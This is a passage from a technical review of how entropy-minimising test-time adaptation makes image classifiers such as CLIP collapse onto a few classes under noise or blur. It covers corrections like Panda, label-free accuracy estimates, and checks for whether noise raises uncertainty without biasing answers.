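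To counter the skew, they divide each image's entropy by $K\hat{P}_c$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\hat{P}_c$ is the predicted class's share of recent predictions. When "geyser" has 25.5 percent of recent predictions, an image predicted as "geyser" gets 1/255 of the weight of an image whose predicted class has an even share. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, average accuracy was 31.4 percent without updates, 32.2 percent with Tent and 49.7 percent with the reweighting. Because the reweighting changes little else, this improvement is good evidence that the skew causes the runaway.

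Average accuracy can hide such failures. Tent raised this network's average accuracy across all pairs of hospitals from 87.4 to 87.9 percent, but accuracy on many pairs ended at about 50 percent, no better than guessing. With the reweighting, the average was 96.5 percent and collapse did not occur on any pair.

### Correcting the skew in CLIP

CLIP's predictions already collapse strongly under noise before any update, so entropy minimisation is especially risky for it. Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, measured the skew on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 as

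$$D = \sum_c |\bar{p}_c - q_c|$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability of class $c$ over the test set and $q_c$ is its true share. The distance is zero when the two match, and at most 1.8 for ten equally common classes. It uses probabilities instead of final answers, so it can miss a collapse that rests on a tiny lead. If every image gets the probabilities 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, all the answers are the same, but $D$ is only 0.06.

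Under Gaussian noise, $D$ grew steadily as Tent processed the 10,000 images. Accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell. Over the whole set, it was 27.5 percent, compared with 35.5 percent without Tent. Averaging predictions over many altered copies of each image was not a good remedy either. It increased the skew for 11 of the 15 corruptions, probably because every copy still contains the corruption.

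Panda estimates the effect of the corruption from images without recognisable objects. It cuts all the pictures in a batch into square patches, mixes them, and assembles a few new images from them. These keep the noise or blur but show no complete teapot or zebra. If $\bar{n}$ is their average embedding, the logit of class $c$ becomes

$$z_c = 100\,(t_c \cdot F - \beta\, t_c \cdot \bar{n})$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the correction. The subtracted term is the same for every picture in the batch, so Panda removes part of the lead that each class gets from the corruption alone. It works like subtracting 2 from "bottle" in the earlier example, except that it estimates the amount from the images.

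On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Panda raised CLIP's accuracy from 11.2 to 14.6 percent under Gaussian noise but only from 23.3 to 24.1 percent under defocus blur, where CLIP hardly collapses. Panda helped more when combined with Tent, raising average accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 62.8 to 71.1 percent. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Deng and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ for each combination and reported the best result. Even with Panda, CLIP still misclassified 85 percent of the noisy ImageNet images, so a shared lead that Panda can remove is only part of the damage.

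Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, obtained larger gains by changing the training objective as well. They looked at how many answers each class received and at the entropy of the average probabilities $\bar{p}$ in each batch. With Tent, about 25 percent of CLIP's answers on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell in one of the ten classes. Their method reduces

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i) - H(\bar{p})$$

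so it rewards confident predictions for single images and varied predictions across the batch. If every image gets the same class with certainty, both terms are zero. Confident predictions spread evenly over 1,000 classes would give $-9.97$ bits, so a collapse is no longer the best solution. The method also leaves the least certain 5 percent of images out of the first term.

Two further steps complete it. One averages CLIP's logits with those from DINO v2, a network trained on images without captions. The other subtracts $\ln \bar{\pi}_c$ from each logit, where $\bar{\pi}_c$ is a running average of the probability that class $c$ receives. With 1,000 classes, a class with an average probability of 25 percent loses about 5.5 points relative to one with an even share. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

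| | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 11.1% | 23.3% | 24.5% |
| CLIP with Tent | 5.2% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 26.0% | 31.1% | 36.9% |

Tent halved CLIP's accuracy under noise, where its predictions were already concentrated in a few classes, but slightly improved it under defocus blur, where they were not. One would expect this if the self-reinforcing collapse occurs only when predictions are already heavily skewed.

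Most of the improvement did not depend on the second network, DINO v2. Without it, the method still averaged 35.0 percent, and adding only the logit correction to Tent gave 30.4 percent. But making predictions more varied is not enough on its own. When Kim and colleagues trained CLIP only to vary its predictions, its accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 35.6 percent, slightly below Tent's 37.0 percent. The full method takes more than twice as long as Tent to process a batch.

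### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images is to average the network's confidence, but this badly overestimates accuracy after a runaway collapse. On ImageNet-C, CLIP with Tent classified about 25 percent of images correctly, but its average confidence was about 65 percent, judging by the calibration error that Kim and colleagues report.

In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) use the word dispersity for how evenly predictions are spread over the classes. They calculated one measure of it, the response distribution entropy, for four ImageNet networks on 95 corrupted test sets (the 15 standard corruptions and the four extra ones, each at five severities). For every network, the rank correlation between this entropy and accuracy was above 0.95, where 1 would mean that entropy and accuracy put the test sets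 in exactly the same order.

Concentrated predictions usually occur with low accuracy across ImageNet-C. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since high accuracy limits how concentrated predictions can be. A high rank correlation also doesn't show how strong the concentration is, because even small differences in entropy can produce a perfect rank correlation.

To combine dispersity with confidence, Deng and colleagues arrange the predictions in a matrix $P$, with one row of softmax probabilities for each of the $N$ images and one column for each of the $K$ classes. The nuclear norm $\lVert P \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along separate directions. Their score divides the norm by its largest possible value:

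$$S = \frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(N, K)\,N}}$$

If all the rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero and the score is low. Three extreme cases with 1,000 classes show why neither confidence nor dispersity is enough alone:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Response distribution entropy | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, spread evenly over the classes | 100% | 9.97 bits | 1 |
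| Certain, always the same class | 100% | 0 bits | 0.032 |
| Every class equally probable, ties broken at random | 0.1% | 9.97 bits | 0.001 |

Average confidence can't distinguish the first two cases, and response distribution entropy can't distinguish the first from the last. The score distinguishes all three, but it doesn't measure correctness, so a network that mistook every class for a different one would also score 1. The method works only because real networks tend to become uncertain or repetitive when they fail.

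Deng, Tu and colleagues compared 12 such measures in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), six based on confidence, two on dispersity and four on both. For each of five networks on ImageNet-C, they calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. The mean $R^2$ was 0.981 for the nuclear norm and 0.876 for average confidence. Most of the gap came from one network, a ConvNeXt, for which $R^2$ was 0.967 with the nuclear norm and 0.543 with confidence. For the other four networks, confidence scored at least 0.93, so it is often a reasonable guide as long as nobody has trained the network to be more certain.

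Noise can make average confidence useless for choosing between networks. When Deng and colleagues ranked 65 CIFAR-10 networks on images with severe Gaussian noise, the more confident networks were hardly more accurate than the others. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.05 for average confidence and 0.94 for the nuclear norm. On severely blurred ImageNet pictures, with a different set of networks, the more confident networks usually were more accurate, and the correlations were 0.82 for average confidence and 0.96 for the nuclear norm.

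Press and colleagues offer another way to estimate accuracy, based on how entropy minimisation changes a network's predictions. They adapt the network for 1,000 steps and count how many of 1,000 images it then classifies differently, giving more weight to images whose initial predictions were confident. Many changes suggest poorly separated clusters and low accuracy. They convert the weighted count into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted to test sets of known accuracy. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average.

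### When uneven answers are correct

Most of these corrections, and the scores based on dispersity, assume that the true classes are about equally common. They are in ImageNet-C, but they may not be in images from a hospital or a wildlife camera. If 85 percent of tissue samples are normal, a network that predicts "normal" 85 percent of the time may be working well.

Correcting predictions that favour "normal" could be dangerous. If the average probability of "normal" is 85 percent, Kim and colleagues' correction lowers the logit for "normal" by about 1.7 relative to the logit for "tumour". The system would then classify a sample as a tumour whenever the network's original probability of "normal" was below 85 percent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer when classes are unbalanced or when similar images arrive together.

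Nielen and colleagues tested their reweighting on ImageNet-C streams in which a single class dominated each batch. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 64.4 percent on mixed batches to 42.2 percent, only slightly above the 39.8 percent it reached without updates. When they averaged the class shares over a longer period, accuracy fell less, from 64.9 to 56.2 percent. Panda does not explicitly assume that classes are equally common, but like re-estimated statistics, it may subtract evidence for a class that dominates the batch.

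Scores based on dispersity also become unreliable when some classes are much more common than others. In the 2023 study, the nuclear norm still worked when the rarest class had at least 40 percent as many images as the most common one, but not at 20 percent or below. Average confidence worked better in the 2025 comparison. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where species counts are very uneven, its rank correlation with performance was 0.91. The entropy of the average probabilities had a correlation of −0.42, so networks with more varied predictions tended to perform worse.

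Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with the expected class shares, if these are known, instead of with an even split. A hospital might estimate these shares from its past diagnoses. Without such information, it is impossible to tell from the number of predictions in each class whether the network has collapsed or most of the images really are of one kind.

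## Can noise or blur raise uncertainty without changing the answer?

Many researchers add noise or blur to images to make a network less certain without changing the pictured object. This works only if the damage shrinks the gaps between the logits without favouring any class. If it also biases the network towards one class, an effect the researchers attribute to uncertainty may come from that bias instead. They can detect a collapse onto a few classes by counting the network's answers, because they usually choose the images and so know how common each class is.

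Researchers often use noise to raise uncertainty because it is easy to apply in graded steps. Some neuroscientists use pixel noise or contrast as a crude estimate of how uncertain an observer is (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022, *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*). Machine-learning researchers do much the same. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tests uncertainty estimates under CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) uses 19 corruptions at all five severities and measures how well the estimates separate damaged images from clean ones. Neither kind of score shows which classes the models predicted.

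Suppose researchers look for units in a network that signal uncertainty. They add noise to photographs and find a unit that becomes more active as per-image entropy rises. If the noise also makes the network answer "bottle" more often, the unit may only be responding to whatever the network treats as evidence for bottles.

### Three models of what damage does to logits

Let $z_c$ be the logit of class $c$ for a clean image and $z'_c$ its logit after the damage. In the simplest model, damage multiplies every logit by the same factor $k$, between 0 and 1:

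$$z'_c = k\,z_c$$

This is the same as using a softmax temperature of $1/k$, so the answer doesn't change. In natural units, the entropy is $H = \log \sum_c e^{k z_c} - k \sum_c p_c z_c$, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dH}{dk} = -k\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the clean logits, weighted by the current probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so entropy rises as $k$ falls. Two noise draws on the same image always lead to the same answer. Two randomly chosen images get the same answer with probability $\sum_c q_c^2$, where $q_c$ is the share of answers in class $c$, and scaling leaves these shares unchanged.

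Independent scatter adds a new random number to every logit, for every image and every noise draw:

$$z'_c = z_c + s\,\varepsilon_c$$

Here each $\varepsilon_c$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If there are two classes and their clean logits differ by $d$, the difference between the two random terms has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, so the original answer stays the same with probability $P = \Phi(d / (s\sqrt{2}))$. Two draws on the same image give the same answer with probability $P^2 + (1-P)^2$, which falls towards one half as $s$ grows.

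Scatter can move entropy either way. The slope of the two-class entropy is $-d\,p\,(1-p)$, as in the analysis of Tent, and differentiating again gives

$$\frac{d^2H}{dd^2} = p\,(1-p)\,\big[d\,(2p-1) - 1\big]$$

This is positive when $d$ is above about 1.54, so a little scatter raises average entropy for images with a clear answer and lowers it for images whose top classes were nearly tied. Very strong scatter pushes average entropy towards zero, because one logit usually ends up far ahead by chance, and the network then gives random answers with high confidence.

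A shared shift adds the same amount $a_c$ to class $c$ in every image. If only one class gains, by an amount $a$, an image switches to that class once $a$ exceeds the lead of its original answer. Two draws on one image still agree, but different images agree more and more often. If $p$ is the probability of the favoured class, entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{da} = -p\,(\log p + H)$$

It rises while $p$ is below $e^{-H}$ and then falls.

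| Model | Answer | Average per-image entropy | Two draws on one image | Different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | unchanged | rises | always agree | agree as often as before |
| Scatter | changes at random | can rise or fall | agree less often | no systematic increase if no class has an advantage |
| Shared shift | moves to the favoured class | usually rises, then falls | always agree | agree more often |

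### A worked example

Take three classes with clean logits of 4, 1 and 0.

| Damage | Logits | Probabilities | Answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | class 1 | 0.40 bits |
| Multiply by 0.25 | 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.54, 0.26, 0.20 | class 1 | 1.45 bits |
| Multiply by 0.594 | 2.38, 0.59, 0 | 0.79, 0.13, 0.07 | class 1 | 0.93 bits |
| Add 5 to the third | 4, 1, 5 | 0.27, 0.01, 0.72 | class 3 | 0.93 bits |
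| Add 8 to the third | 4, 1, 8 | 0.02, 0.001, 0.98 | class 3 | 0.14 bits |

Scaling by 0.25 and adding 5 both raise the entropy, but only the addition changes the answer. Scaling by 0.594 produces the same entropy as adding 5, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. Adding 8 makes the prediction wrong and more certain than it was on the clean image.

Suppose two more images have clean logits (0, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 4), so that the three images start with three different answers. Scaling preserves all three answers, while adding 5 to the third logit collapses them into class 3. Under scatter with $s = 3$, the first image keeps its answer in about 68 percent of draws, and two draws for that image give the same answer only about 51 percent of the time.

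Real noise or blur can combine scaling and shifting, as in the default account. A shift of 1.5 can't overturn a lead of 4, but it changes the answer if scaling by 0.25 has already cut the lead to 1.

Noise can also favor a particular class without changing the answer. If it adds 3 to the third logit, the probability of class 3 rises from 2 to 26 percent, but class 1 remains the most likely. An experimenter who checked only the final answer would wrongly conclude that the noise had only made the network less certain.

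Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, also argue that the direction of an entropy change is not enough on its own, since higher entropy can mean either appropriate caution or a lost ability to distinguish the options. They tested 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, and compared each change in entropy with the change in how well confidence matched correctness. Noise can also lower entropy. In *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025), entropy dropped at higher noise levels for one standard method, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

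### The models in published work

Deng and colleagues justify Panda, their correction for CLIP, with a proof that uses scatter. An image's score is the sum of a class signal with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent corruption term with a standard deviation of $s$, both with mean zero. The network predicts one of two classes from the sign of the sum, and its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{s}$$

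That is 75 percent at $s = 1$ and 60 percent at $s = 3$. But the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the answers stay evenly split however strong the corruption is. The proof explains how corruption can reduce accuracy, but not why CLIP's answers concentrate in one class. To explain that, the corruption term must have a nonzero average.

A single network can also have separate mechanisms for scaling and shifting. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each token corresponds to a class. Some units in the last layer, called entropy neurons, lengthen the model's internal vector in directions that hardly affect any logit. A normalisation step then divides the vector by its spread, which shrinks the logits together. When the researchers fixed these units at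 their average activity, the model's entropy changed considerably, but its top prediction rarely changed.

Other units, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the output towards or away from the token frequencies in ordinary text, which serve as a default answer for a language model. The study did not cover image classifiers, but it shows that a trained network can regulate its confidence by scaling and shifting its logits at the same time.

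### Experiments that vary noise and contrast separately

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) tested whether noise and contrast affect confidence only by changing how hard the task is. If so, two conditions with equal accuracy should produce equal confidence. The networks classified each image and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The images were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and tilted striped patches, with contrast and Gaussian pixel noise set independently.

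For MNIST, the researchers compared a contrast of 0.27 at one noise level with a contrast of 0.54 at twice that level. Accuracy was about 55 percent in both conditions, but the networks were more confident when both contrast and noise were high. People show the same bias. The training images determined its direction:

| Varied in training | Confidence in the high-contrast, high-noise condition |
|---|---|
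| Contrast and noise independently | higher, by about 0.05 |
| Contrast only | higher, by about 0.27 |
| Noise only | lower |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | no difference |

A network trained on images that vary only in noise learns that noise predicts mistakes, while one trained on images that vary only in contrast learns to rely on contrast and can be overconfident about a high-contrast but noisy image. Kozyra, O’Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, add that a similar bias can be rational when an observer considers many alternatives. The effect of noise on confidence therefore depends on what the observer has learned, which options it considers, and how much information the noise destroys.

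Webb and colleagues matched accuracy, but that doesn't control for class bias. With ten equally common classes and 55 percent accuracy, a network could still choose the same class for up to 55 percent of the images. Their main measure of how well confidence tracks correctness allows for "response bias", but this means a tendency to report high or low confidence, not to choose one class. A severe collapse onto a few classes is unlikely, because the networks had trained on noisy images. However, the low-contrast CIFAR-10 condition had a contrast of 0.08, slightly below the training minimum of 0.1.

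In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) trained 25 copies each of a small network, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50 to judge which way striped patterns tilted. Across three conditions, contrast rose together with noise or another source of variability, while accuracy stayed at about 70 percent. Confidence rose with contrast and variability in every network and in all three main experiments, and the effect remained after temperature scaling.

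They then varied each factor alone in the small network. Higher contrast moved the average output activations for the two tilts further apart, while more variability moved the averages closer together and increased the spread around them. In terms of the three models, variability caused both scaling and scatter. But adding the same amount to every activation changes neither the distance between the averages nor the spread around them, so these two measures can't detect a shared shift.

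Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to distinguish two classes from a bias towards one of them. Let $h$ be the fraction of class 2 images that an observer labels as class 2, and $f$ the fraction of class 1 images that the observer mislabels as class 2. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(h) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\big]$$

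Here $d'$ measures discrimination and $c$ measures bias. An observer who classifies 75 percent of the images in each class correctly has $c = 0$. An observer who classifies 90 percent of class 2 and 60 percent of class 1 correctly has the same overall accuracy, but chooses class 2 for 65 percent of the images and has a $c$ of about $-0.51$.

In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019), Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues measured this bias in people. Participants judged the average tilt of several striped patches, and a cue told them which tilt was more likely. Shekhar and Rahnev report that people shifted their bias less in response to the cue when contrast and variability were both high. They suggest that the shift may have been the same size but had less effect because the evidence was more spread out. Similarly, a shift of 1.5 in the worked example's logits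 matters only when the gaps are small.

Some studies exclude data spoiled by bias. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves a size-comparison task out of its summary for Gemma 4 12B because accuracy was only 50.9 percent and a bias towards one response dominated the answers. Excluding such data is sensible, but checking for near-chance accuracy detects only the most severe cases.

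### Checks and their costs

The simplest check is to report how many answers each class received at every noise level, next to the same counts for clean images. It needs no access to the logits. With 200 images, it can show that one of 1,000 classes got 20 answers, but that is too few images to estimate most of the other classes' shares. It also misses any shift too small to change the answer.

To find such shifts, researchers can compare the logits of each clean image with those of its noisy copy. Only differences between classes matter, so they should first subtract the average change over all classes, as *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for its own logit correction. Scaling can also change a class's average logit, however, so it is safer to fit a line for each pair of classes $c$ and $j$ across many images:

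$$z'_c - z'_j = k\,(z_c - z_j) + (a_c - a_j) + \text{residual}$$

The slope estimates the scaling, and the intercept estimates the shared shift. The residual combines random scatter with effects specific to each image, which can be separated by testing every image with a second noise draw. The method requires access to the logits, clean originals and at least three runs per image. The line is only an approximation if the damage affects different objects differently.

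Noise-only inputs show which classes a classifier favors when there is no object. Developers of models that describe images already use such inputs to estimate and remove a bias. *SHIELD* (2025) runs random noise images through the image network, averages the resulting features and subtracts the average from the real picture's features. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) uses a noisy copy of the picture instead. According to *CONCOR* (2026), this method multiplies the noisy copy's logits by a weight and subtracts them from the original picture's logits. With noisy pictures, the models tended to name objects that were common in the training data, whether or not those objects were in the picture.

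A noisy copy may still contain evidence for the real object, which the subtraction then weakens. Pure static avoids that problem but may affect the network differently from noise on a photograph. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) notes that the noise level in the contrastive method needs careful tuning, and favors leaving the image out. An ordinary classifier needs an image, however, and blur can't exist without one. For blur, the nearest equivalent to pure static is a set of blurred images with shuffled patches, as in Panda.

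Using several kinds of damage helps separate uncertainty from the side effects of any one kind. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, propose this as a test of whether brain activity represents uncertainty. For example, activity that varies with rain may represent uncertainty about an approaching car, or just the rain. If darkness causes the same uncertainty and the same activity, uncertainty is the better explanation. Researchers could test a network similarly by training a simple program to predict the network's errors from its features under noise, then testing that program under blur and low contrast.

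The drawback is that the researchers must match the conditions for uncertainty, and entropy alone isn't enough for this if some of the damage also shifts the logits. Lippl and colleagues say that no fixed number of sources is enough, although sources with little else in common make a stronger test. Two kinds of damage that favour the same class would make a poor test.

Researchers can also keep the damage fixed and vary uncertainty in another way. Walker and colleagues note that people are less certain about oblique angles than about horizontal and vertical ones, so an experiment can change uncertainty without changing noise or contrast. With photographs, researchers could select images whose answer stays the same at every severity while the entropy rises. Sui and colleagues give a suitable measure for a question with $K$ options:

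$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\Big[1 - \sum_{j} \pi_j^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the fraction of the five severities at which the model chose option $j$, so $G$ is zero if the answer never changed. They used $G$ to find images whose answers changed, but it can also identify stable ones. An image that received the favoured class at every severity would also score zero, so the model's answer on the clean image should match its answers on the damaged versions and should not be the favoured class.

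Keeping only some of the questions can change the mix of images in a test set. Sui and colleagues kept 849 of 4,000 questions, and the final set had a larger share of charts, maps and web pages and a smaller share of driving scenes than the original. Selecting for stable answers would probably favour large, distinctive objects, so the results might not apply to harder pictures.

Ambiguous images can raise uncertainty without noise. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures that lie between two classes for a network, such as a bird and a monkey. The entropy of the pictures correlated with people's response times, so the pictures were ambiguous to people too. In the three-class example, raising the second logit from 1 to 3.5 increases the entropy from 0.40 to 1.03 bits, and class 1 remains the top prediction. The two classes would tie exactly on the boundary,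 so an experiment that needs a fixed answer should use pictures slightly to one side of it. Such pictures take more work to make than noisy ones, and they test uncertainty between two chosen classes, not the general loss of detail that noise and blur cause.
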